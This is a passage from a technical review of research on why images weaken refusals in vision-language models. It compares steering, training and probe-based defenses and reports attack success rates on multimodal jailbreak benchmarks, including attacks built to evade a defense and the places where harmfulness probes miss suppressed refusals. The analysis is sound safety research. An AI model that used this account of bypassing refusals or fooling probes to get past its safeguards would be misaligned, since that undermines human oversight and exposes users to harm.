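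The paper's correction, JRS-Rem, subtracts the part of the image-induced shift that lies along $d$:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{img}} - a\,d.$$

It does this just before the first word of the reply, at layers where the cosine similarity between the shift and $d$ is above 0.2. The direction comes from 50 answered and 50 refused requests. Since $d$ has length one, multiplying both sides by $d$ gives

$$\hat h\cdot d = h_{\text{img}}\cdot d - (h_{\text{img}} - h_{\text{text}})\cdot d = h_{\text{text}}\cdot d.$$

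JRS-Rem thus moves the activation to the position along $d$ it would have without the image. ShiftDC does something similar but needs a caption.

The next table shows attack success rates, first without JRS-Rem and then with it. All the images combine an illustration with printed words. In the last two columns, the text prompt is harmless and the harm is in the image.

| Model | HADES, harmful text | MM-SafetyBench, harmful text | HADES, harmless text | MM-SafetyBench, harmless text |
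|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 67.0% → 35.3% | 67.2% → 19.1% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 73.1% → 5.1% | 66.8% → 9.2% | 62.3% → 12.9% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 73.1% → 5.7% | 67.7% → 3.6% | 47.7% → 12.6% |

Removing a random direction instead left LLaVA's rate on harmful text from HADES at 84.2%, so the choice of direction matters. Halving the correction lowered the rate to 46.2%. An attack optimized to evade JRS-Rem succeeded on at most 14% of 100 requests, only slightly more than the 12% for an attack designed without regard to JRS-Rem.

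JRS-Rem barely affected performance on ordinary tasks. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and its scores on two other benchmarks did not change. But none of these benchmarks consists of harmless requests that sound alarming, which a correction toward refusal is most likely to affect.

Newer models also have fewer successful attacks for the correction to prevent. With harmful text from HADES, the attack success rate without any defense was 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The state that Wei and colleagues describe may exist in those models too, but an image rarely seems to trigger it when the harm is in the text.

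### When the harm is only in the picture

In the three-group experiment, the harm was clear from the text of the prompt alone. The separation between harmful and harmless inputs therefore doesn't show that a model recognizes harm in a picture. It is also consistent with the poor accuracy of Zou and colleagues' probes, which had to detect harm in pictures.

Wei and colleagues did test harmless prompts with harmful images, and three of their results suggest that their account extends to these inputs:

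- Many of the harmful answers contained warnings.
- Projecting activations onto $d$ distinguished refused from answered requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers.
- JRS-Rem lowered the attack success rate in all three models, although its direction came from requests with harmful text.

The AUROC compares harmful inputs that the model refused with harmful inputs that it answered, so it measures refusal rather than recognition of harm. A model could represent the answered requests as entirely harmless and still produce the same result. A test of recognition is missing, and would need a probe that separates harmful from harmless pictures when the prompt is the same.

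The success of JRS-Rem is harder to interpret here than with harmful text. The correction returns the activation to the position along $d$ that the prompt has without its image, but here that prompt is a harmless request to demonstrate an unnamed activity. The model has no obvious reason to refuse it, so the image can't simply have moved the activation away from a refusal. The model may treat such an incomplete request as something it can't help with, which would place it closer to refusals for reasons unrelated to harm. The scoring would not reveal this, because it counts any reply as a refusal unless at least two of three judging methods label it harmful. But ordinary questions about pictures are also incomplete without the picture, and their shifts were close to zero, so this is at best part of the explanation.

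Wei and colleagues chose images that also contained printed words so that the model would not misunderstand the picture, but the harm was therefore still partly in writing. The ten models that Li and colleagues tested refused printed requests more often than harmful scenes, so results for printed words may not apply to photographs.

In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four open models requests in which the picture carried part of the meaning, then had a judge model examine the replies that weren't refusals. Between 83% and 98% of these replies at least partly addressed the request's unsafe purpose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models perceived the requests correctly and that the failure lies in the safety mechanism.

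That rules out one explanation, that the models simply misunderstood most of the pictures. But a model can identify a pictured object and explain how to make it without representing the object as dangerous. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a reply shows recognition only if it names, describes, alludes to or warns about the specific hazard. A reply that treats the request as ordinary has missed the harm, however accurately it answers. Judging recognition and refusal separately gives four outcomes:

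| | Refuses | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Misses the hazard | Blind refusal | Deflection |

The recognize-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis predicts informed compliance. Zhang and colleagues' figures don't show how many of the replies belong in that category.

The two accounts are therefore compatible if each is applied only to the inputs it covers. When an image is added to harmful text, the evidence favors Wei and colleagues, although they need harder harmless examples to show that what survives is a representation of harm. When the harm is in the picture, models often identify the content well enough to act on it, but whether they represent it as harmful before replying is still open. Zou and colleagues may have missed such a representation because their training set was small, and no result from Wei and colleagues demonstrates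 one.

### What this means for a probe

If vision-language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in text models, an image that suppresses refusal may leave the encoding of harmfulness intact. A harmfulness probe could then still flag the requests that the model wrongly answers, while a refusal probe would miss many of them because suppressing refusal also lowers its score.

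The difficulty is that a probe trained on text may measure both. Suppose each activation has one coordinate for harm and one for refusal, and that a model refuses every harmful request in the training text. The difference-in-means direction from harmless to harmful text is then (1, 1), and the threshold halfway between the two groups is 1:

| Input | Harm | Refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
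| Harmful text, refused | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful text with an image, answered | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The answered request scores exactly at the threshold, so with a little noise the probe would miss about half of such requests, even though the harm coordinate hasn't changed. The scores of harmless requests don't change, so the drop isn't an offset shared by all requests. Zou and colleagues' error rates show a similar pattern, in which harmful scores appeared to fall much more than harmless ones. This mechanism can't explain why their probes trained on pictures also did poorly, since those probes could have relied on the harm coordinate alone.

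Choosing training examples by the model's behavior doesn't necessarily separate harm from refusal. Li and colleagues trained their probes on harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered, and discarded the rest. This suits their aim of finding neurons involved in refusal, but the two groups still differ in both harm and refusal. A probe that better isolates harmfulness would also need training examples of harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

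Even a probe that measures only harmfulness, not refusal, might miss some attacks. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful text jailbreaks had significantly lower harmfulness readings at the end of the instruction in most of the models it tested. Its harmfulness direction could also induce refusals of harmless questions, so the lower readings may partly reflect refusal. Still, it would be risky to assume that a model always recognizes the harm in requests it fails to refuse.

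A probe can also read activations during the reply. Chua and colleagues hypothesize that a text model may still recognize harm while generating an answer, even after a jailbreak has suppressed refusal at the prompt, and they compute separate harmfulness and refusal directions for the response tokens. This could help with images when the model's answer is the first text to describe the pictured harm. However, such a probe can flag harm only after the model has begun to respond.

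## Whether the refusal boundary learned from text still works for images

When a model answers a harmful request because of an image, its refusal mechanism may have stopped working on such inputs, or it may still work but not be triggered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is intact and that harmful inputs with images bypass it. Their training method, MMAligner, aims to move those inputs back to where the model refuses.

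### The same requests with and without images

The experiment used 972 harmful requests from eight categories of MM-SafetyBench. Each had a text-only version and a version in which an image carried part of the meaning. The table shows how often models refused.

| Model | Text only | Image and text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 |
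| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 |

The average drop for the four open models was 31.61 points. Llama 3.2 Vision has no image tokens in its input sequence. Its language model gets information from the picture through extra attention layers. Its refusals still fell about as much as LLaVA-NeXT's, so a gap between image and text tokens in the input sequence can't be the only cause of the drop.

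Adding an image can also make a hosted model refuse more often. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, a blank image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 3% to 36% on harmless prompts that covered the same topics as harmful ones. That experiment added the image to a complete request, while Zhang and colleagues moved part of the request into the image.

A drop in refusals could also mean that the image version expresses the harmful intent less clearly. Zhang and colleagues ran two checks for this. In one, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the two versions had the same intent, and rated 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs as matching. But the judges received only the text part of the image version. In one of the paper's examples, that text is a request for steps to perform an activity named at the bottom of the image, so the activity can't be identified from the text alone. The instructions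 also described the second prompt as the intended counterpart of the first, so the judges may have assumed that the image supplied the missing details.

The other check, in which a judge compared unrefused replies with the original text request, is better evidence. Most replies at least partly addressed the unsafe request, but only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's addressed it fully, and another 69% addressed it partly. LLaVA-NeXT's reported percentages are exact sixteenths, which is impossible for the roughly 933 requests it didn't refuse, so the check probably covered a smaller sample.

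The measured refusal rates depend on what counts as refusing. In the first comparison, LLaVA-1.5 refused 6 of the 972 image versions (0.62%). In a later test on 772 of them, the same model without any defense refused 196 (25.39%). These figures can't come from the same scoring method. Under the scoring instructions in the paper's appendix, warnings, generic information and mere descriptions of the image count as refusals, and the first comparison may have used a narrower definition. The earlier experiments make a drop in refusals plausible, but its size is uncertain.

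### How the boundary is estimated

Zhang and colleagues randomly paired the last-token activations of harmful text requests that the model refused with those of safe text requests. They subtracted one from the other in each pair, then applied singular value decomposition to the matrix of differences to find the line along which the differences were largest, which they call the safety subspace. Unlike standard PCA, this method can detect a shift that all pairs share.

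To get a direction for the experiments, they used the normalized difference in means,

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{refused, text}} - \mu_{\text{safe, text}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{refused, text}} - \mu_{\text{safe, text}}\rVert}.$$

This is a refusal direction much like the one Arditi and colleagues computed, so it combines harm with refusal. The layer chosen for each model was the one where refused and safe text were least similar. These layers were between 72% and 91% of the way through the language model.

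They then looked for the point on this direction at which refusal begins. For each of 20 harmless inputs, they replaced the activation $h$ with $h + a\hat d$ and searched for the smallest $a$ that made the model refuse. The median of these 20 values is the refusal boundary, $\tau$. An input's position is its distance from the average harmless input along the same direction:

$$s = (h - \mu_{\text{safe}})\cdot \hat d.$$

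Inputs with $s > \tau$ are inside the boundary, where the model should refuse.

For image-and-text inputs, the method takes only the direction from text. It estimates $\tau$ separately for text and for image-and-text inputs, and it measures the position of an image-and-text input relative to harmless inputs with images. The paper's summary, however, describes a single boundary that remains valid across modalities.

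### Where harmful inputs with images land

The next table shows the share of harmful inputs inside the boundary.

| Model | Layer | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23 of 32 | 31.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 29 of 32 | 31.8% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24 of 28 | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 30 of 40 | 89.0% | 51.9% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in the activations, but a shift shared by all inputs would move $h$ and $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ together and leave $s$ unchanged. Either the harmful inputs moved closer to the harmless ones, or images raised the boundary $\tau$. The paper's plots show that harmful inputs with images were much closer to harmless ones than harmful text was, so the two were less separated along the text direction, as Zou and colleagues' error rates also suggested.

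Yin and colleagues found a pattern that could cause this loss. Benign and jailbreak images shifted activations in similar directions, but at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B the jailbreak images shifted them further. That direction partly overlaps with the direction from refused to answered text, so a harmful image would lower a request's refusal score more than a harmless one would.

However, the positions explain little about why the model fails to refuse. The share of image-and-text inputs inside the boundary is close to the share that each model refused. For Qwen2.5-VL, 42.6% were inside the boundary and 49.8% were refused. The corresponding shares were 51.9% and 49.3% for Llama, and nearly zero for both LLaVA models. In such late layers, an activation's position on a refusal direction is close to a prediction of the reply, so it can't show whether the model recognized the harm.

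### What steering can and cannot show

The main evidence that the mechanism still works comes from an intervention on 50 harmless image-and-text inputs per model. When the researchers moved the activations a distance $\tau$ along $\hat d$, the models refused 68% to 92% of the inputs. Moving the same distance in the opposite direction produced refusals for 0% to 8%, and moving at right angles to $\hat d$ produced refusals for 0% to 18%.

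The high refusal rates are partly built into the design. By definition, $\tau$ is the distance at which about half of the 20 calibration inputs led to a refusal, so similar inputs should reach roughly that rate. The comparison with the other two directions is more informative because it shows that refusals depend on the direction of the change, not just its size.

So the later layers can still produce a refusal when an image is present, and a direction computed from text can trigger it. This doesn't show that the same direction detects harm in images.

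Steering tests how layers after the intervention respond to a change along $\hat d$, while detection depends on how well the earlier layers separate harmful from harmless images along $\hat d$. Because the researchers supplied the change themselves in the steering experiment, it could have worked just as well on a model whose vision encoder output only noise.

In practice, too, a direction can steer refusal without separating safe inputs from unsafe ones. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), text directions increased refusals of unsafe images even though both safe and unsafe images projected toward refusal before re-centering. Conversely, *Compositional Unalignment* reports directions that detected harmful combinations of image and text with an AUROC of up to 0.99 but did not control refusal.

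Steering is also easier at late layers. Yin and colleagues subtracted the average image-induced shift at three depths in each of five models. Refusals, counted by refusal words, rose by 6 to 29 points at the early layers and by 54 to 79 points at the late ones. An intervention near the output can change little besides the choice of words, so its success is weak evidence that the model has processed the picture correctly.

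A better test would measure, without changing the activations, whether $\hat d$ ranks harmful photographs above harmless ones when the question is the same. It would have to include harmful photographs that the model answers questions about, because otherwise $\hat d$ could score well just by predicting refusals.

### Training inputs to cross the boundary

MMAligner trains the model to place harmful image-and-text inputs inside the boundary. If $\delta = s - \tau$ is an input's distance past the boundary, the loss for harmful inputs is

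$$\lambda_1 \log\big(1 + e^{-\delta}\big) + \lambda_2 \max(0, \delta)^2.$$

The first term penalizes inputs that fall short of the boundary. The second penalizes inputs that go too far past it, because overshooting could make the replies incoherent. With the paper's weights of 0.5 and 0.05, the total is lowest about 1.2 units inside the boundary. Training alternates between this loss and another that keeps the activations of harmless image-and-text inputs close to their original values. It uses LoRA and 200 of the 972 pairs.

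Average refusal rates for the four open models rose sharply:

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, 772 held-out requests | 38.1% | 99.8% |
| VLGuard, harmful images and text | 36.2% | almost 100% |
| JailBreakV-28K, three types of jailbreak | 43.0% | 98.5% |
| SaLAD, everyday hazards | 23.8% | 75.0% |

Every model refused fewer than 4% of harmless image-and-text inputs, and average scores on two benchmarks of ordinary performance fell by 1.1% and 1.6%. This is a much better trade-off than most of the earlier corrections achieved. But the paper's examples of harmless inputs are about economic growth and vaccination, so a model that had started to refuse anything alarming could still have had a low refusal rate on this test.

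Some of the "refusals" are also not refusals in the usual sense. In two of the paper's examples, the trained LLaVA-NeXT describes the image instead of helping with hidden cameras or a threatening message, and the scoring counts this as refusing. This is safe, but it isn't evidence that the input triggered a refusal mechanism learned from text.

CMRM and ShiftDC reached average refusal rates of about 62% and 63% on MM-SafetyBench, but this comparison is weak because the researchers tested simplified versions of both methods. Their version of ShiftDC, for example, uses no captions and shifts every input by the same amount. In a more useful comparison, the researchers trained only the projector on the same 200 examples. This raised refusals to 70.8% but lowered the score on one ordinary benchmark by about 10%. Changing how images enter the language model therefore helped, but less than changing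 the language model itself.

Zhang and colleagues describe the training as reactivating an existing mechanism without adding new knowledge. They may be right about the output side, but the training examples label which image-and-text inputs are harmful, and the loss trains the model to refuse those inputs. The small amount of data and the good results on other benchmarks suggest that the network already had usable information about the harm. One test would be to use the same loss and 200 examples to train a model to refuse questions about a harmless category of images, such as animals. If that worked equally well, MMAligner's efficiency would show only that a model can easily learn to refuse any category it recognizes.

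The new refusals were fairly durable. After further training on 1,000 ordinary examples, the models still refused 83% of the harmful MM-SafetyBench requests, compared with 44% for models given ordinary safety fine-tuning. Small pixel changes designed to push an input back across the boundary led to harmful answers at most 5% of the time.

The paper excludes harm that exists only in the image, such as sexual pictures, because a language model that never learned to refuse such content in text has no refusal to reactivate. Many of its test images also contain printed phrases that name the harmful activity. The results are therefore strongest for requests that someone could have expressed in text.

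### Adding harmful-text directions to risky inputs

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* studied requests whose text is harmless on its own but dangerous when combined with the image. The researchers read 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the risky element. In the other 63%, it responded to that element without treating it as dangerous. For example, it identified a pistol and then gave advice on swapping its parts.

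The researchers tested whether the activations behind refusals of harmful text could help. At each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they computed the average activation for harmful text that the model refused, minus the average for risky image-and-text inputs that it failed to refuse:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful text}} - \mu_{\text{risky image}}.$$

Adding $v$ to the activations of the risky inputs made refusal much more likely, especially in the layers where refusal is most easily triggered (19 to 30 in Qwen and 20 to 48 in Gemma).

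This isn't a direction fitted on text alone, because one end of it comes from the inputs that the researchers wanted to correct. Adding it at full strength moves the average risky activation to

$$\mu_{\text{risky image}} + v = \mu_{\text{harmful text}},$$

which is exactly the average of the inputs that the model refuses. It would be surprising if refusals had not increased. As in Xu and colleagues' caption experiment, the intervention supplies activations from text that states the harm.

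Adding $v$ generally made the models more likely to refuse harmless questions about pictures as well. But at layer 16 in Qwen and layer 15 in Gemma, just before the main refusal layers, it had a much larger effect on risky inputs than on harmless ones. Both groups received the same vector, so the difference must come from the inputs. This suggests that the activations already differed between the two groups in a way that later layers could use once the vector had moved the inputs closer to refusal.

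It is less clear whether that something was harm. The risky inputs came from safety benchmarks and mostly asked for advice, while the harmless ones came from MM-Vet, which tests abilities such as recognition, reading text and math. A request for advice may be easier to turn into a refusal than a question about what a sign says. A better control would pair similar requests for advice with harmless pictures.

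The paper's method, SRT, starts from the most selective direction and trains it further while the model stays frozen. The table shows the share of unsafe replies on SIUO, where the image and text are each harmless alone, and on VLSBench, where the image is unsafe.

| Model | SIUO, before | SIUO, after | VLSBench, before | VLSBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% | 19.8% | 34.1% | 1.5% |
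| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 23.4% | 69.4% | 3.0% |

Most of the improvement came before the extra training, as the untrained direction had already lowered Qwen's rates to 25.1% and 3.9%. The share of SIUO replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9% in Qwen and from 33.7% to 61.0% in Gemma, so the method did more than increase refusals. The training used 300 examples from VLSBench, but a version trained on SIUO did about as well on VLSBench, with 3.2% and 2.7% unsafe replies. MM-Vet is a poor measure of side effects because all of its questions were in the training set. On a separate test of open-ended questions about images, Qwen's score fell from 95.1 to 94.0.

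The researchers also argue that the models pay too little attention to visual risks. At the refusal layers, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention given to text, while image tokens with a harmful meaning received 3.0% of the attention given to the image. These shares aren't comparable, because one harmful word is a large part of a short prompt, while a small object takes up few of an image's hundreds of tokens. Comparing harmful objects with harmless ones of the same size would be more useful.

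### The neurons behind refusals of text and pictures

Steering adds a signal to the model, whereas Li and colleagues removed signals from components that drive refusals of text and checked whether refusals of pictures also fell. They defined a neuron as any single coordinate of a layer's feed-forward or attention output at the last input token.

The researchers first used linear probes, which compared refused harmful requests with answered safe ones, to narrow about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates per model. For each of the 500 highest-ranked candidates, they replaced the neuron's activation with its average on safe requests and measured how much the probability of starting with refusal words fell across 250 harmful requests. A neuron passed if its effect was significantly larger than those of 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when the main ones are disabled,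 they then held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the search twice. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set.

The same procedure, run on pictures of harmful scenes paired with a neutral question, found almost no visual safety neurons. The next table shows the number of each kind of neuron, how often the model refused harmful scenes and harmful requests written in an image, and how the refusal rate for scenes changed after disabling each set of neurons.

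| Model | Text / visual neurons | Scenes refused | Written requests refused | Without text neurons | Without visual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | 62.1% | 78.8% | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | 56.3% | 72.3% | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | 89.2% | 95.1% | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | 88.7% | 97.6% | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | 93.4% | 100.0% | −32.7 | +1.5 |
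| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | 50.8% | 93.9% | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | 57.8% | 89.2% | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 / 9 | 55.4% | 87.1% | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 / 0 | 89.1% | 99.5% | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 / 0 | 10.4% | 61.7% | +0.2 | – |

Each model had at most nine visual neurons, so the two sets could share only a few members, and comparing their effects is more informative. Disabling the text neurons lowered the refusal rate for openly harmful written requests by about 43 points from 92, averaged over all models and image conditions, and the rate for pictured scenes by about 20 points from 65. Refusals of pictures therefore depend partly on neurons found with text, but most remain when those neurons are disabled.

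This is better evidence than steering that the mechanism learned from text responds to pictures. If holding a set of neurons at their safe averages lowers refusals of harmful scenes, those scenes must have moved the neurons away from those averages without anyone adding a signal, as steering does. However, the neurons may only pass on a decision made elsewhere, and the neutral question's request for steps could itself have raised their activations. Running the same test with harmless scenes would help separate these effects.

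Disabling the neurons also has different effects in different models. In Qwen3.5-9B, it mostly removed standard phrases such as "I cannot", and a judge still counted most of the replies as refusals. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Qwen3-VL-2B, it changed whether the model refused.

A similar complication affects Li and colleagues' finding that text safety needs about five linear directions and visual safety at least 50. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five text directions lowered refusals by 5 points and removing 100 lowered them by only 7, so the five directions clearly don't account for all of text safety. Removing 50 visual directions lowered refusals of images by 53 points, but removing 50 random directions also lowered them by 25. The visual signal still appears to be more spread out, which would make it hard for any single text direction to capture.

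When a question is unrelated to the picture, what the picture shows also has little effect on how often some models refuse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 3.5% of safe questions without an image, 18.4% with an ordinary photograph and 18.6% with a harmful one. Most of that increase seems to come from the mismatch between question and picture. Qwen3-VL-32B, by contrast, refused 8.8% with an ordinary photograph and 24.8% with a harmful one.

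### Refusal signals when image and text conflict

According to *Compositional Unalignment*, *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Kun Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the magnitude of the refusal vector collapses in the middle layers when the modalities conflict.

If the refusal vector is the difference between two groups' average activations, its length collapses only when those averages move close together. An offset that shifts both groups equally can't cause this. A probe could still rank inputs well if the spread within each group also shrank.

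Zhang and colleagues' steering results would also be compatible with a collapse in the middle layers. They intervened only in later layers, so their steering could produce a refusal even if the model's own signal had already been lost.

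## Text refusal directions in recent models, before and after re-centering

Zhang and colleagues showed that pushing a model's activations along a text direction can make it refuse. Detecting unsafe pictures without such a push is a harder test. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) asked five recent models to caption safe and unsafe pictures. The task was the same for both, so any difference along a direction had to come from the pictures.

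### A direction from written requests alone

The researchers took 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 100 harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct. For each model, they kept the ordinary instructions it answered and the harmful ones it refused. At every layer, they subtracted the mean activation for the answered instructions from the mean for the refused ones, both taken at the last input token, and scaled the result to length one to get $\hat d$. The calculation uses no images. Like Arditi and colleagues' direction, $\hat d$ combines harm with refusal.

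An initial experiment on Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5 8B changed each activation in proportion to its component along the direction:

$$\bar h = h + \alpha\,(h\cdot \hat d)\,\hat d.$$

At most layers, the models then refused more unsafe pictures than safe ones, so the text direction had some effect specific to unsafe content. But they often refused safe pictures too, and at layer 10 Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them.

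### The separation score

To find out why, D'Incà and colleagues measured how well the direction distinguishes safe pictures from unsafe ones. Their separation score is the average cosine similarity with the direction for unsafe pictures, minus the average for safe pictures:

$$\mathrm{Sep} = \underset{\text{unsafe}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(h,\hat d)\;-\;\underset{\text{safe}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(h,\hat d).$$

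Safe and unsafe images both projected strongly toward refusal. The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

To re-center the activations, the researchers then gave each model a set of randomly colored images, averaged the resulting activations into $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$, and subtracted this average from the activation for every picture. The separation score rose across layers in all three models. In the paper's plots, unsafe pictures moved toward the refused text and safe pictures toward the answered text.

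Re-centering subtracts the same vector from every picture's activation, which changes neither the pictures' ranking along $\hat d$ nor the difference between the average projections. The cosine changes because it divides each projection by the length of the activation, and re-centering removes a large shared part of that length. If the average projections differ by 4 and raw activations have a length of 100, the separation score is about 0.04. If the activations have a length of 20 after re-centering, the score is about 0.20. This arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which is that re-centering recovers safety information that a visual component had obscured.

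The higher score therefore means that safe and unsafe pictures already differed along the text direction, and that the main problem was where to put the threshold. The score doesn't show how much the two groups overlap, because it ignores the spread within each group, and the paper doesn't report AUROC.

### Why the models answered pictures that projected toward refusal

Without any intervention, the five models refused only 0.2% to 22.9% of the unsafe pictures. These low rates seem to conflict with the finding that those pictures projected strongly toward refusal.

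The conflict comes from measuring the projection from zero. As Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out, the zero vector is not a neutral activation. Typical activations can be far from it, so a projection needs a reference point $v_0$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(v - v_0)\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

The text model Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced gibberish when the component of its activations along the refusal direction was set to zero. It wrote coherent text when that component was instead set to its average for harmless prompts.

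An invented example shows how a picture can project toward refusal and still get an answer. Suppose that a model refuses when the projection is above 35:

| Input | Projection from zero | After subtracting the colored-image average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 30 | – |
| Harmful text | 40 | – |
| Colored image | 31 | 0 |
| Safe picture | 30 | −1 |
| Unsafe picture | 33 | +2 |

All the projections are positive when measured from zero, including the one for harmless text, but the model refuses only the harmful text. Amplifying these projections would push every picture toward refusal. After re-centering, the unsafe picture is the only picture with a positive projection.

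The cutoff for refusal could also differ between pictures and text, as it may in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where they estimated a separate boundary for each. In either case, the same score means different things for a picture and a sentence.

### Whether images now shift activations the other way

Zou and colleagues found that images moved the activations of older LLaVA models toward "safe", while D'Incà and colleagues describe a visual component aligned with refusal. The measurements differ because Zou and colleagues measured a shift by subtracting a caption's activation from the picture's, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measured the picture's projection from zero. In the invented example, the safe picture projects strongly toward refusal but scores the same as harmless text, so there is no shift.

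Other evidence suggests that the direction of the effect differs between models. A blank image made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more borderline prompts and made LLaVA-1.5-7B give more harmful replies. *The Uncontrolled Variable* also reports a 7-point increase in refusals for Gemma-3-12B, both through a commercial host and when the researchers ran the model themselves, and concludes that the difference in sign between models is real. These results are consistent with images shifting activations toward refusal in Qwen3-VL and perhaps Gemma 3, but the study measured only replies, not activations. Subtracting text activations from image activations for the same requests in both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL would test this more directly.

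Re-centering doesn't depend on the answer, since it removes the average offset whether that offset points toward refusal or away from it.

### How MARS decides when and how far to steer

D'Incà and colleagues built a steering method on the re-centered activations, called Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). It needs no images of harmful content. For each input, it subtracts the colored-image average and keeps the projection only if it is positive:

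$$s=\max\big(0,\,(h-\mu_{\text{neutral}})\cdot\hat d\big)\,\hat d.$$

The gate applies no push to inputs that score below the average for colored images. Its condition is the same as $h\cdot\hat d>\mu_{\text{neutral}}\cdot\hat d$, so it moves the threshold from zero to that average.

The size of the push comes from the averages for answered and refused text. MARS computes the distance $\rho$ from the re-centered activation to the nearer of the two, then scales the push to that length:

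$$\bar h = h+\frac{\rho}{\lVert s\rVert+\epsilon}\,s\;\approx\;h+\rho\,\hat d \quad\text{when the gate is open.}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The strength doesn't depend on how harmful the input appears, although the paper calls it adaptive. Two images equally far from the nearest text average get the same strength, even if one scores just above the threshold and the other far above it.

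The researchers describe $\rho$ as the radius of a trust region, within which activations should still resemble ones the model normally produces. This is optimistic because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, most of the distance to a text average may be at right angles to $\hat d$. If the entire distance is at right angles, a push of length $\rho$ along $\hat d$ increases the activation's distance from that average from $\rho$ to $\sqrt{2}\,\rho$.

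MARS makes this change at one layer, which it chooses mainly using text. It scores each layer on how closely its direction matches one computed from other text datasets, how accurately the text averages classify new prompts, and how far safe prompts fall on the safe side of the midpoint. It then rescales these scores, adds them and picks the layer with the highest total. The chosen layers ranged from 22 to 26, including layer 26 of 34 in Gemma 3. During the reply, MARS steers only the first generated token.

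MARS uses the colored images to decide which inputs to push toward refusal. Unlike CMRM and other corrections based on blank images, it leaves the image's offset in the activation that the model goes on to use.

### Refusals with and without re-centering

The main test used ViSU, a dataset of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images in 20 categories. The table gives the percentage of images that each model, including a version of MARS without re-centering, refused to caption.

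| Model | Safe, unmodified | Safe, no re-centering | Safe, MARS | Unsafe, unmodified | Unsafe, no re-centering | Unsafe, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 18.2 | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 | 99.2 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 97.1 | 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 | 63.9 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 | 14.8 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 97.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 51.1 |

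Molmo2 gives the clearest evidence of an offset. It refused almost every picture without re-centering, but after re-centering it refused 68.1% of the unsafe pictures and 7.3% of the safe ones. Because re-centering only subtracts one vector, the model's activations must already have distinguished unsafe pictures from safe ones.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how well the text direction ranks unsafe pictures above safe ones in Molmo2. Without re-centering, nearly every picture led to a refusal, so a push along $\hat d$ seems to be enough to make this model refuse. If the push was about as strong with re-centering, roughly 68% of unsafe pictures and 7% of safe ones scored above the colored images. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC is about 0.91. Zou and colleagues' error rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B implied an AUROC of about 0.79, though with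 different pictures and prompts.

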